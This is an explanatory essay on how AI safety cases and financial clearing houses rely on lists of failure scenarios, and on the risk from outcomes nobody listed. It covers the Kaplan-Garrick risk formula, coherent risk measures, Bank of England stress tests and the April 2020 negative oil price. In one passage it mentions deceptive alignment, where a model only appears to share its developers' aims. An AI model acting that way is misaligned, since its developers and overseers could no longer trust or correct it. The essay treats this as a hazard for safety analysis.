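# AI safety cases that list failure scenarios, and the clearing-house record of outcomes nobody listed

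## What a list of worst cases can and cannot bound

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal start of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. It has since spread to carmakers, healthcare providers, owners of high-rise buildings and, in the past few years, developers of the most capable AI systems. Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a research programme that sketches what safety cases might look like for models more advanced than existing ones.

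Many safety cases rest on a list of ways the system could cause serious harm, with an argument that each is unlikely or contained. This limits the total risk only if nothing important is missing from the list. Finance has decades of experience with similar arguments, because clearing houses size their reserves from listed scenarios of market stress, and when a list turns out to be wrong, someone loses a measurable amount of money.

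### The clearing house and its reserves

A clearing house, or central counterparty (CCP), is a firm that becomes the seller to the buyer and the buyer to the seller once two traders agree on a deal, so that neither depends on the other's solvency. As long as everyone pays, its gains and losses cancel. If a member defaults, the clearing house still owes the winners money that the member has not paid. The Bank of England's *2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025) places these firms "at the core of UK and global financial systems".

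Two pools of money back the promise. Initial margin is collateral that a member posts in advance against the losses its own positions could cause. The Bank of England's *Draft supervisory statement on CCP margin* (2025) specifies that it has to cover the period from the last collection of collateral until the clearing house has liquidated the defaulter's positions. The default fund is money that all members pool to absorb losses beyond a defaulter's own resources. The clearing house covers losses first with the defaulter's margin and default fund contribution, then with a slice of its own capital known as "skin in the game", as the UK government's *Expanded Resolution Regime for Central Counterparties Consultation* sets out. After that, the other members' money is at stake, including that of members who had nothing to do with the losing trade.

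Under the usual standard, Cover-2, a clearing house's prefunded resources must be large enough to survive the default of the two members whose failure would cost most. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes results of its 2025 stress test of central counterparties* (2025), every UK clearing house met this standard in the Bank's severe stress scenario. Regulators ask for scenarios that are "extreme but plausible", which leaves out extreme scenarios considered implausible. In *Why Is a CCP failure very unlikely?* (2021), Dennis McLaughlin, of the clearing house LCH, and Ron Berndsen explain why such firms rarely fail, but acknowledge that nobody can exclude the "extreme-and-implausible" case, in which the clearing house runs through all its funded resources and has to look for more.

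### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the argument from a list has three premises and a conclusion.

1. These scenarios are ways in which the system could cause serious harm.
2. For each scenario, the evidence keeps the probability of serious harm below a stated bound.
3. The list is complete: no outcome that matters lies outside it.
4. Therefore the total probability of serious harm is no greater than the sum of the bounds.

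The third premise is the completeness claim. Authors often leave it unstated, and most of the work goes into the second premise. The worked example in Feakins and colleagues has this structure. Its top-level goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Two "hazardous events" support the goal: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Each event has controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, and each control has supporting evidence. The two events are illustrations, chosen from many, and the paper says it is currently unclear which events a developer ought to identify. Even if a developer completed every part of this structure perfectly, the top-level goal would not follow without a further claim that nothing is missing from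 it.

Safety cases do not aim to map every failure scenario, as Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. The people who write them look for the smallest body of evidence that makes a credible argument, and that evidence may be a formal proof or compliance with a standard. A case built wholly on such evidence has other weak points. Yet the same paper's example of a claim that a safety case might make is that "all key hazards have been identified, estimated and mitigated", which is a claim of completeness softened by the word "key". Lists are also the normal form in older industries. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes it as common engineering practice to enumerate hazards first and then divide the safety case among them.

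So it matters how developers compile the list. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) looked at the safety frameworks of several AI developers and found mentions of expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades the search for unknown risks separately. One framework scored 0% on it because the graders found no procedure for discovering new kinds of risk before deployment. The same framework left misalignment off its ordinary list of risk domains on the grounds of its "exploratory nature". People sometimes leave a known outcome off the list because they do not know how to analyse it.

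### The term that the evidence does not reach

The engineers Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick gave the problem its standard mathematical form in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981). They defined risk as a set of triplets, each consisting of a scenario, its likelihood, and its consequences. They also took up a complaint about the Reactor Safety Study, a large 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents. Critics had said that the real list of scenarios is infinite while any analysis is finite, and they worried about the scenarios the analysts had not thought of.

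Kaplan and Garrick conceded the point and added one more row to the table, a category called "other" that holds everything not listed elsewhere. With scenarios s₁ to s_N on the list, the probability of serious harm H becomes

P(H) = P(H and s₁) + P(H and s₂) + … + P(H and s_N) + u

where u is the probability of serious harm through an unlisted outcome. The equation needs categories that do not overlap. If they do overlap, the right-hand side counts some harm twice and is still an upper bound. Now let the evidence show that harm through scenario i has a probability of at most bᵢ. Then

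P(H) ≤ b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N + u

and the completeness claim amounts to setting u at zero, or at something too small to matter.

In a hypothetical case, a developer lists ten scenarios and shows that each has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing serious harm in a year. The combined risk from the listed scenarios is then at most 1 in 10,000. If u, the risk from unlisted scenarios, is 10 in 10,000, the bound on the total is 11 in 10,000, eleven times the number in the safety case. Halving the risk of every listed scenario, which might take years of work, would lower that bound to 10.5 in 10,000.

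Evidence about a particular scenario tightens that scenario's bᵢ but does not change u. General safeguards are a partial exception. Cutting a system off from the internet may well prevent harms that nobody listed, but estimating how much it lowers u requires knowing something about those harms.

Kaplan and Garrick gave the critics two answers. The first was that u is a probability like any other and analysts can estimate it from evidence, though how to do so is a large question. The second was that incompleteness alone cannot count against building reactors, since an analysis of any alternative would also be incomplete. That argument holds if the options have unlisted terms of similar size, but it is much less persuasive when one option is a new kind of machine and the other is to keep using a familiar one.

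The complaint was still current 37 years later, when Garrick (2018) said in a keynote address, *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, that if he had to pick one criticism of quantitative risk analysis that stood out over all others, it was that the assessments are not complete. He put much of the blame on compliance, because analysts know how to do better but regulations do not require it. Finland's nuclear regulator raised a similar doubt about the planned waste repository at Olkiluoto, finding that scenario methods may partly lack "comprehensiveness" (Tosoni, Salo and Zio, 2017).

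### Reserves as worst cases

A clearing house can avoid adding up probabilities. In the simplest scheme it takes a member's positions, works out the loss Lᵢ in each listed scenario, and asks for the largest:

margin = max(0, L₁, L₂, …, L_N)

To size a Cover-2 default fund, the clearing house goes through the scenarios again. For each one, it calculates how far each member's loss would exceed that member's own resources, then adds the two largest excesses. It uses the largest total from any scenario.

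This looks crude, and one might expect a more refined rule to escape the dependence on a list. A theorem by Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath closes off that hope for a wide class of rules. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, asked what properties a sensible measure of risk should have. Let Ω be the set of possible outcomes. Let X be a position, described by its gain or loss in each outcome, and let ρ(X) be the cash that its owner must add to make it acceptable. (A negative ρ means that cash could come out.) Leaving interest aside, they call ρ coherent if it has four properties:

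- Adding an amount of cash c to a position lowers the requirement by exactly c.
- A position that does at least as well as another in every outcome never needs more cash.
- Doubling a position doubles the requirement, and likewise for any other multiple.
- Two positions together never need more than the two separately.

The last property rewards diversification. Value at risk, a popular measure, lacks it. This measure reports the loss that a position has only, say, a 1% chance of exceeding. *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* notes that value at risk also does not reflect how large the largest losses are.

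The theorem states that ρ is coherent exactly when there is a set 𝒬 of probability measures on Ω such that

ρ(X) = the largest value of E_Q[−X] over all Q in 𝒬.

A probability measure assigns the outcomes in Ω weights that add up to one, and E_Q[−X] is the expected loss under the weights Q. One direction of the proof is easy. Expected loss is linear in the position, and the largest of several expected losses has all four properties. For the other direction, we start with the set of all positions that the rule accepts without extra cash. The four properties make this set a closed convex cone, which is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space corresponds to a set of non-negative weights on the outcomes. Scaled to add up to one, these weights form a probability measure under which every accepted position has an expected loss of zero or less.

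The largest loss over a list is the special case where each Q puts all its weight on a single listed outcome. Averaging the worst 5% of losses is another case, with a richer 𝒬. Every coherent rule is a worst case over some set 𝒬, and Artzner and colleagues refer to the "universality of scenario-based methods".

The modeller first fixes the set of outcomes, Ω, and the theorem then describes how cautious one can be about them. The most cautious choice of 𝒬 contains every probability measure on Ω, and even that yields only the worst loss in Ω. An outcome outside Ω has no weight under any Q, and X is undefined there. If two positions have identical gains and losses on Ω, every coherent measure on Ω assigns them the same reserve, even if in some outcome outside Ω one would break even and the other would ruin its owner.

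### Three candidates and a fourth

In an invented example, an exchange lists contracts on an election with three candidates, Adams, Baker and Cole. The winner's contract pays a dollar and the others pay nothing. Traders pay the price after the result, so the clearing house relies on margin until then. A trader buys one contract on each candidate, at 41, 33 and 23 cents, for 97 cents in all.

| Winner | Trader receives | Trader owes | Result |
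|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 100 | 97 | +3 |
| Baker | 100 | 97 | +3 |
| Cole | 100 | 97 | +3 |
| Somebody else | 0 | 97 | −97 |

The clearing house lists only the outcomes in the first three rows. The trader gains 3 cents in each, so the clearing house requires no margin and the trader posts none. Then a late entrant wins, and the trader owes 97 cents and may not have the money.

Making the listed scenarios more severe would not have helped. The expected gain is 3 cents whatever probabilities one gives to Adams, Baker and Cole, so by the theorem every coherent measure on those three outcomes gives the same answer. The risk manager can assume a landslide for the outsider Cole or a collapse of the favourite on the last day, and the margin stays at zero. A safety buffer set at a quarter of the margin would also be zero.

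A cruder rule in the Bank of England draft would have done somewhat better. It caps the margin reduction for offsetting positions at 80% of the difference between the sum of the margins on the separate instruments and the margin on the combination. The three contracts could lose 41, 33 and 23 cents, so their separate margins total 97 cents, while the combination needs none under the listed scenarios. The cap allows a reduction of 77.6 cents and leaves 19.4 cents of margin on election night. That is still far too little, but it is more than any listed scenario would require. The draft permits a full offset only where "fundamental economic relationships" set an absolute limit on the loss, not where a larger loss is merely improbable. A clearing house with three candidates on its list could argue in good faith that one of them has to win and that it therefore meets this test.

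The prices also hinted at a missing outcome. If three contracts that supposedly cover every outcome cost 97 cents together, the market may be putting the chance of somebody else winning at about 3%. The trade is then exactly fair, because a 97% chance of gaining 3 cents offsets a 3% chance of losing 97. Adding the fourth row, however, raises the margin to 97 cents, and few traders will tie up 97 cents to earn 3. Completing a list can therefore end the business that the list was meant to support, which gives everyone involved a reason not to look hard for the missing row.

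### Worse than assumed, or not on the list

A stress scenario can also fail because the assumed loss is too small. Suppose another trader holds only the Adams contract, bought at 41 cents, and the clearing house assumes that its price could fall to 30 before the position is closed. The clearing house therefore collects 11 cents. If the price falls to 20, it is 10 cents short. A fall in Adams was already on the list, so the fix is to assume a larger one.

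The line between the two sorts of failure can blur because the entries on a list are categories. Kaplan and Garrick observe that "pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, and someone could say afterwards that a late entrant's victory was a severe case of "election upset". A practical test is whether a larger number in an existing row would have required enough money. It would have for the holder of the Adams contract, but no number would have been large enough for the holder of all three contracts. In that second case, the actual outcome space, meaning the outcomes that can occur and the consequences of each, was different from the one in the model. It can differ in four ways.

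The late entrant is a *value outside the assumed range*. The model has a variable for the winner, but the modeller had ruled out the value it takes. A price model with a floor at zero has the same weakness if prices can go negative. So does an AI safety case if the next model easily passes its hardest test, because nobody has measured capability above that level.

In a *combination assumed impossible*, events that are each on the list happen together. A trader on the other side might sell all three contracts for a total of 103 cents, assume that exactly one candidate will win, and expect to pay out a dollar and keep 3 cents. If the election ends in a dead heat and the exchange pays out on both leaders, the trader owes two dollars and loses 97 cents. AI developers run a similar risk when they analyse two safeguards separately and assume that the two will never fail at once.

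A *changed rule about consequences* alters what follows from an event that was on the list. Suppose a third trader buys Adams for 41 cents on this exchange and sells Adams for 44 on another, which locks in 3 cents whoever wins. Adams wins, which was a listed outcome, but the first exchange voids its contracts and cancels the purchase, while the second holds the trader to the sale, so the gain of 3 cents becomes a loss of 56. In the notation above, Ω is the same and X has changed. Similarly, an AI model can behave just as its evaluators predicted and still do harm they had not considered, if somebody has since connected it to a payment system.

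The last is a *new path to harm*. For example, a thief empties the clearing house's collateral account on a night when nobody is counting votes. No list of candidates, however long, would have included this theft, because it has nothing to do with the election. The AI counterpart is a missing risk model, where a risk model describes how a capability leads through some actor or event to a harm. To find the missing model, a developer has to ask what else the system touches, because more testing along the paths already described will not reveal it.

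## How clearing houses design, check and revise stress scenarios

A clearing house uses a milder list of scenarios to set the margin that each member posts, and a harsher list to set the size of the default fund. Regulators in the EU and the UK prescribe how a clearing house draws up and tests these lists and when it must change them.

### Sixteen scenarios for margin

In 1988 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) introduced SPAN (Standard Portfolio Analysis of Risk), a way of setting margin that exchanges around the world later adopted. SPAN revalues a member's positions in a product under 16 scenarios, each combining a change in price with a change in volatility, the size of the price swings that traders expect. Volatility matters because options cost more when traders expect larger swings. The clearing house first chooses a range for the price change and another for the volatility change.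 The price range might be set, for instance, at a move that the market exceeds on only one day in a hundred.

| Scenarios | Price | Volatility | Share of loss counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Unchanged | Up or down | All |
| 3–6 | Up or down by a third of the range | Up or down | All |
| 7–10 | Up or down by two thirds of the range | Up or down | All |
| 11–14 | Up or down by the whole range | Up or down | All |
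| 15–16 | Up or down by two or three times the range | Unchanged | About a third |

SPAN bases the margin on the largest loss in the table, then adjusts it for spreads between delivery months and offsets between related products.

Suppose a futures contract trades at 100 and the clearing house sets the price range at 6. The owner of one contract loses 6 in the worst of the first 14 scenarios and posts 6. Another trader has sold an option that pays the buyer the difference if the price ends the day below 85. The price never drops below 94 in the first 14 scenarios, so on the option's last day the seller appears to risk nothing. In scenario 16, the price falls by three times the range, to 82, and the seller owes 3, of which SPAN counts about 1. The last two scenarios are there for sellers like this one, but the seller would still be far short of money if the price fell to 70 and they owed 15.

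SPAN also needs a formula that turns each scenario into a gain or a loss. In April 2020 CME had to switch the formula for its oil options to one that could handle prices below zero. Many clearing houses have since moved to value-at-risk models, which use the price moves from hundreds or thousands of past trading days as their scenarios and apply them to today's positions.

### "Extreme but plausible"

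The default fund is for days worse than those that margin covers. Two bodies of central banks and regulators, the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures (CPMI) and the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), set the international standard in their 2012 *Principles for Financial Market Infrastructures*. The principles require clearing houses to hold enough resources for a wide range of stress scenarios in extreme but plausible market conditions. These should include the worst price swings on record, several defaults at once and forward-looking scenarios. The principles set no numerical threshold for how extreme a scenario has to be, or for how implausible it must be before a clearing house can ignore it.

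The EU turned these principles into detailed law in the *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 153/2013* (2013), which the UK kept after leaving the EU. Under Chapter VII, *Default Fund*, each clearing house writes its own definition of "extreme but plausible". Its risk committee discusses the resulting framework, and its board approves it. The clearing house must identify every market to which a member's default would expose it. For each market, it searches the past 30 years, or as far back as reliable data go, for the periods that would have put it at greatest risk. It adds hypothetical scenarios, which may draw on judgement as well as statistics. It must also consider extreme moves in several markets at once and allow for past correlations breaking down.

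The same chapter makes a completeness claim by requiring the framework to identify "all the market risks" that a default would bring, which means falling prices, thin trading and collateral that loses its value. A later article of the regulation also requires clearing houses to consider the failure of the banks and custodians they depend on, which can cause harm without a price change first.

If a clearing house leaves an old price move out of its stress scenarios because it decides the move could not plausibly happen again, it must justify the omission to its regulator. It has no such duty for events that have never happened, so a risk manager can leave one out without telling anybody why.

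### Checking the list

Back-testing is the simplest check. Every day the clearing house compares the losses on members' positions with the margin set by its model, and counts an exception whenever the loss is larger. A model designed to cover 99% of days should produce two or three exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. Many more suggest the margin is too low. A year with no exceptions proves little, because an accurate model has about an 8% chance of producing none.

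A back-test gives no information about events that did not occur during the period it covers. Regulation No 153/2013 allows that period to be one year, or less if the clearing house began to clear the contract more recently. An event with a 1-in-50 chance of occurring each year is absent from a one-year period 98% of the time, and from a ten-year period 82% of the time. In the invented election market with three listed candidates, the back-test would have shown no failures until the late entrant won.

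Sensitivity tests avoid some of this by changing the model's assumptions instead of waiting for the market to move. Analysts recalculate margin coverage using data from the most volatile periods on record, or assuming that prices that usually rise together move apart. Clearing houses must also validate their models in full, including the reasoning behind them and the choice of stress scenarios. Title IV, *Requirements for CCPs*, of the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) requires independent validation.

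| Check | Minimum frequency |
|---|---|
| Back-test the margin; run standard stress tests | Daily |
| Analyse the results in depth; run sensitivity tests | Monthly |
| Run reverse stress tests; review default procedures | Quarterly |
| Validate all models; review the scenarios; rehearse a default | Yearly |

An ordinary stress test calculates the losses under chosen market conditions and checks whether any of them exceed the money available to cover them. A reverse stress test searches for market conditions under which losses would exceed that money. Analysts consider how believable those conditions are only after finding them.

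An analyst who begins with plausibility may dismiss an outcome before anybody has worked out what it would cost. Article 57 of Regulation No 153/2013 therefore requires clearing houses to model conditions beyond those they consider plausible. They must then use the results to help identify the extreme but plausible scenarios on the ordinary list. If a clearing house discovers that a 25% fall in the price of one metal would ruin it, the risk committee has to reconsider whether such a fall is implausible.

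Even so, a reverse test can find only scenarios that the searcher can represent. If a program searches only the outcomes in which Adams, Baker or Cole wins, it will find no 97-cent loss for the trader who holds all three contracts, and its operator will conclude that the trader is safe. A person who asks how the trader could lose 97 cents may well think of a fourth candidate. Article 57 refers to "market conditions" and lets the clearing house decide how to search for them.

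Clearing houses also rehearse defaults. In November 2025, the UK clearing houses and 35 others simultaneously practised for the default of a major member, according to the Bank of England's annual report on financial market infrastructures (2026). Staff hedged and auctioned the imaginary defaulter's positions without serious trouble, but some participants thought parts of the exercise could better reflect a wider market crisis.

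### Changing the list

The clearing house itself revises the scenarios, in consultation with its risk committee. It must review them at least once a year, and sooner if market developments or a material change in the contracts it clears undermine the assumptions behind them. Material changes to the framework go to the board. EMIR also requires the regulator to validate a significant change to a model before the clearing house adopts it.

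Some of these rules work as revision triggers, which are observations fixed in advance that oblige a model's owner to change it. Under Article 56, a clearing house whose tests show too little margin or too small a default fund must raise its coverage to an acceptable level by the next margin call. It must also trace the source of each exception and decide whether to recalibrate the model or change it fundamentally. That choice is close to the distinction between a listed outcome that proved worse than assumed and an outcome nobody had listed. The regulation does not include a way to tell which has happened, and recalibrating takes less work than a fundamental change.

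A trigger based on test results can fire only after the tests or the market have produced the bad outcome. The trigger for new contracts works earlier, because a clearing house knows it is about to add a product before anyone has lost money on it. That may make it more useful against unlisted outcomes.

A clearing house can call for more margin within a day, but a new model has to pass a committee, a validator and a regulator. Under the regulation, stress tests are also supposed to adapt quickly to new risks. The Bank of England has proposed shorter procedures for approving margin models and new products. Faster model approval would help clearing houses correct a faulty list of scenarios, but approving products sooner would also bring in new outcomes sooner.

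### Who pays, and in what order

If the scenarios prove too mild, the loss passes through layers called the default waterfall. It is charged first to the defaulter's resources, then to the clearing house's own capital (its "skin in the game"), then to the other members' default fund contributions. If these run out, the clearing house can use its "powers of assessment" to demand more cash from surviving members. UK rulebooks allow up to three such calls in six months, according to the Bank of England. With a single defaulter, the Bank assumes that the clearing house can call an amount equal to the surviving members' default fund contributions.

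In an invented case, a member defaults and its positions lose £500 million.

| Layer | Available (£m) | Used (£m) | Loss remaining (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulter's margin and default fund contribution | 340 | 340 | 160 |
| Clearing house's skin in the game | 20 | 20 | 140 |
| Other members' default fund contributions | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Powers of assessment | 100 | 40 | 0 |

If the loss had been £600 million, it would have used up all four layers and left £40 million uncovered. The clearing house could then have asked for more cash, paid winning traders only part of their gains, or cancelled contracts.

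This money is available whatever caused the default, so the waterfall gives some protection against outcomes that nobody listed. But the clearing house used its scenarios to decide how much to hold. In September 2018, losses from one trader's default at Nasdaq's clearing house reached the other members' contributions.

### The Bank of England's 2025 test

The Bank of England also runs its own stress test of the three UK clearing houses, ICE Clear Europe, LCH and LME Clear. In earlier years its staff scaled up particular historical episodes. The Bank's *Key elements of the 2025 CCP Stress Test* (2025) describes a new procedure, in which staff fitted a probability distribution to past market shocks and drew 100,000 candidate scenarios from it. They then filtered the candidates by severity, by estimated losses and by how well each matched a story about trade fragmentation and heavily indebted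 governments.

The winning scenario specifies shocks to about 900 market prices and rates. The FTSE 100 falls by 16% in two days, Brent crude oil by 17% and copper by 10%, while the yield on ten-year UK government bonds rises by 0.79 percentage points in five days. The Bank rates the scenario as a 1-in-3,500 event relative to the historical distribution. This figure therefore describes how unusual the scenario is only among the moves that the fitted distribution can produce.

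Each clearing house extended the shocks to all its products and sent the Bank of England the resulting gains and losses on its members' positions. The Bank then worked out which two members' defaults would cause the largest losses and how much of the clearing house's resources those losses would use. ICE Clear Europe would use 19% of its default fund and LME Clear 12%. At LCH, which has a separate default fund for each of several services, the losses would use almost none of the other members' money. Selling a defaulter's large positions can also push prices down, and when the Bank added that cost, the shares rose to 39% at ICE Clear Europe and 53% at LME Clear.

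Such results depend heavily on the choice of scenario. Bank staff estimated the effect of the main scenarios from 2023, 2024 and 2025 on the positions held in each of those years. The 2024 scenario caused the largest losses in all three cases, because some of its shocks exceeded anything on record. At LME Clear, nine of 18 non-bank members lost more than their own resources in the 2024 test. None did in 2025, when the metals shocks went in the opposite direction. The Bank attributes the milder results of 2025 to the scenario.

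To test beyond the original scenario, staff multiplied the shocks by 1.5, 2 and −1. Multiplying by −1 reversed the scenario, so that share prices and oil rose and interest rates fell, though volatility shocks kept their direction. The reversal raised losses at every service except LCH's EquityClear. At ICE Clear Europe, use of the default fund rose from 19% to 30%, partly because the reversed oil shocks exceeded the largest price rises ever observed. Losses beyond defaulters' resources more than doubled at SwapClear, LCH's service for interest rate swaps, but no default fund ran out.

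In its "Reverse Stress Test", the Bank combined the larger multipliers with up to five defaults and slower sales of the defaulters' positions. It says this is "not strictly a reverse stress test" because staff did not look for each clearing house's precise breaking point. Losses exceeded ICE Clear Europe's default fund once the shocks reached 1.5 times their original size. With the original shocks, losses exceeded the fund only with at least three defaults plus the cost of selling large positions. LCH's RepoClear, which clears loans secured on UK government bonds, could survive two defaults even when the shocks doubled.

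Multipliers reveal little about missing outcomes because they keep all the shocks in the same proportions. If x is the list of 900 shocks, then −x, x, 1.5x and 2x all lie on one straight line in a 900-dimensional space. Oil and copper fall together in x, 1.5x and 2x and rise together in −x, so no multiple of x can produce a loss that requires oil to rise while copper falls.

### Fifty thousand scenarios

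The Bank's second exercise explores scenarios that lie off the line. Staff began with more than 800 risk factors, the prices and rates that determine what members' positions are worth. They used principal component analysis to find patterns in how these factors had moved in the past. One pattern might be all interest rates rising together, and another might be long-term rates rising while short-term rates fall. The analysis replaces the factors with combinations of them, called components, which are uncorrelated in the historical data. A hundred components captured more than 90% of the variation.

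Each scenario x is approximately Wz, where W is a fixed table of more than 800 rows and 100 columns, estimated from past data, and z is a set of 100 random numbers that determine how strongly each pattern appears. These numbers can be uncorrelated on ordinary days and still take extreme values together in a crisis. To allow for this, staff fitted a copula, a function that describes how variables depend on one another separately from how each behaves alone. They then drew 50,000 values of z and converted each into shocks to the original factors.

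Most of the 50,000 were ordinary, so the staff kept only severe ones. They measured severity partly by Mahalanobis distance, which asks how unusual a set of moves is given how the factors normally move together. For two factors, with moves x and y measured in standard deviations and a correlation of ρ, the squared distance is

d² = (x² + y² − 2ρxy) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose two metals have a correlation of 0.9. If both rise by two standard deviations, the scenario's Mahalanobis distance, d, is about 2.1. If one rises by two and the other falls by two, d is about 8.9. The second scenario is far more extreme, even though each metal moves by the same amount, because the two usually move together. A clearing house that gives members a discount on margin for offsetting positions in the two metals ought to worry much more about the second scenario.

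The filter also kept only scenarios with large estimated losses and removed those that closely resembled others. This left around 200 scenarios for each clearing service, or about 1,000 in all. Staff estimated the losses with a simplified model, which is less precise than having the clearing houses revalue every position. In the vast majority of scenarios, the defaulters' own resources covered the losses. According to the results report, fewer than 10 scenarios exhausted the prefunded resources of any clearing house, but the Bank's later annual report gives the number as ten. All of these scenarios included shocks to major risk factors that were larger than the historical worst.

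The Bank concluded that clearing houses hold resources of an appropriate size. For market moves of the kinds in its data, this is much better evidence than a single scenario could give. But it does not give a probability of failure. Dividing ten by 50,000 would not produce one, because the filter removed near-duplicates and the staff never priced the scenarios it discarded.

### What a fitted distribution can produce

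Scenarios drawn from a distribution fitted to historical data can combine moves that never occurred together, such as a fall in shares like that of 2008 and a rise in gas prices like that of 2022. They can also include larger moves than any on record, since the tails of the distribution continue past the worst observation. This method can therefore list some of the combinations that a risk manager would otherwise have assumed impossible.

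The number of draws limits how much of the distribution the exercise covers. An outcome with a 1-in-50,000 chance on each draw has about a 37% chance of being absent from 50,000 draws. Another 200,000 draws would bring that below 1%. More draws make it easier to find rare outcomes to which the distribution gives some probability, but not the following ones, to which it gives none.

A risk factor that is absent from the data, such as the price of a new contract, has no row in W, so no value of z can move it. Modellers can use a related price instead, but then they are assuming that the two prices will keep moving together.

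The simulation also cannot produce some movements of the included factors. If the prices of two grades of oil have moved in lockstep for 20 years, the difference between them has hardly varied, so the analysis may discard the pattern in which they diverge. Every simulated scenario will then keep the two prices together, unless the modeller adds the discarded variation back. The Bank rightly says that its scenarios can break historical correlations, but they do so most easily where those correlations have already varied.

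The way a modeller records prices can also limit the prices a simulation can produce. If the data are changes in the logarithm of a price P, every simulated price is P multiplied by eʳ, where r is the random change. This product is positive for any r, so the simulation cannot produce a negative price, however many draws it includes.

The simulation does not vary the payout rules. Each draw changes x, and the valuation model then calculates the loss with the same function L. If an exchange cancels trades, or settles a contract at a price other than the expected one, L itself changes. The simulation could include such a change only if somebody thought of the new rule and wrote a second version of L. The simulation also cannot produce a theft of collateral, because it draws only prices.

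### Clearing in 2026

Soon afterwards, in late February 2026, war broke out in the Middle East and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. Brent crude rose from about $72 a barrel to a peak of about $118 in March, and gas prices rose as well. Both had fallen in the Bank's main scenario. They had risen in the reversed scenario, which the Bank had included as a simple exploration and had not calibrated for plausibility. However, the actual rise was spread over weeks, while the scenario's oil shock took place over two days.

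The Bank of England judged that the UK clearing houses had coped well. They handled record trading volumes without disruption, took extra measures in some cases, and did not appear to make the stress worse. The Bank also called the episode an important test of margin models, including those based on value at risk, and said it would keep assessing their performance. Clearing banks, which stand behind their clients' trades, complained that the models had set margins too low.

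The two views are compatible. A margin shortfall costs a clearing house money only if the member defaults before making it up, so margin can be too low on many days without anybody losing money. Margin models can also be expected to set lower margins after a quiet period, because they are based on recent prices. The Bank of England had noticed this in its stress tests. The main scenarios of 2023 and 2025 caused almost the same losses, but clearing houses used more of their pooled money in 2025 because margins had fallen as the turmoil of 2022 receded.

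The error was in the size of the assumed price move. Every relevant model included oil prices, and a larger assumed move would have produced more margin. In the record stress breach at the Japan Securities Clearing Corporation (JSCC) in 2026, a listed stress likewise proved too large for the money set aside to cover it. Back-testing and recalibration are good at correcting such errors if the clearing house survives the first one.

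Regulators are paying more attention to what happens after a clearing house has used up its prefunded money. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, has added a recovery component to its sixth stress test of clearing houses, with results due in early 2027. Recovery means the steps a clearing house takes to cover its remaining losses and stay open, such as calling for more cash or reducing payments to winning traders.

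In the UK, the Bank of England's *Ensuring the resilience of CCPs* (2025) proposed moving many of the requirements for clearing houses from legislation into the Bank's own rulebook. The Bank published near-final rules on 16 November 2026 and expects to make them final in 2027 (Wraight, 2026, *Bank of England eases CCP capital and margin plans as final rules slip*). The rules require clearing houses to put a second layer of their own capital at risk ("skin in the game"), alongside the members' default fund, so that their owners have more to lose from poor risk management. The Bank reduced the amount it had first proposed and gave clearing houses until 1 April 2028 to comply. Clearing houses will also have to give clients an indication of the margin calls they could face across stress scenarios, which would let people outside the clearing house see some of the assumptions in its models.

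Wraight also reports that both layers of the clearing house's capital will be able to absorb losses that do not come from a member's default. Such losses can come from investments, legal claims or cyberattacks, none of which a list of market scenarios covers. The capital would be available even if nobody had predicted the event, but someone still has to decide how much is enough.

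## Oil below zero, April 2020

On 20 April 2020, the main American oil futures contract settled at minus $37.63 a barrel, so sellers were paying buyers to take oil. The contract had never traded below zero in its 37 years, and many pricing formulas and computer systems treated zero as the lowest possible price. But people in the market had anticipated negative prices. CME, which owns both the exchange and the clearing house, had published a plan for them 12 days earlier.

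### Oil with nowhere to go

The contract is for 1,000 barrels of West Texas Intermediate (WTI), a light crude, with a separate contract for each delivery month. Anyone who still holds a contract to buy when it expires has to take delivery at Cushing, Oklahoma, where many American pipelines meet. A buyer who has no use for the oil must therefore sell the contract before then.

In early 2020, the pandemic cut demand for oil faster than producers cut supply. OPEC and its allies agreed in April to reduce output by 9.7 million barrels a day, but only from 1 May. Until then, the surplus went into storage. *Trading in NYMEX WTI Crude Oil Futures Contract* (2020), a staff report from the American futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, states that the tanks at Cushing were about half full in mid-March and 76% full by 17 April. Press reports suggested that customers had already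 booked most or all of the remaining space.

Open interest, the number of contracts still outstanding, was also unusually high. Traders held 108,593 May contracts at the start of trading on 20 April, 69% more than the average for that stage over the previous 12 months. Those contracts covered about 109 million barrels, while the tanks at Cushing could hold about 76 million. This would not matter in an ordinary month, because most holders sell their contracts or switch to a later month before expiry. But the May contract was due to expire the next day, and almost all the traders outside the oil business, who held 54% of the contracts to buy, still had to sell.

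### The day's trading

The session opened on Sunday evening, New York time, at $17.73. The price fell slowly overnight, then faster from about noon on Monday. The exchange's circuit breakers, which halt trading for two minutes after a large move within an hour, tripped more than 30 times in the May contract.

| New York time | Price of the May contract |
|---|---|
| Sunday, 6:00 p.m. | $17.73 |
| Monday, 2:08 p.m. | Falls below zero |
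| Monday, 2:28 p.m. | −$39.55 |
| Monday, 2:29 p.m. | −$40.32, the lowest of the day |
| Monday, 2:30 p.m. | Settles at −$37.63 |
| Monday, 8:04 p.m. | Back above zero in the next session |
| Tuesday, 2:30 p.m. | Settles at $10.01 |

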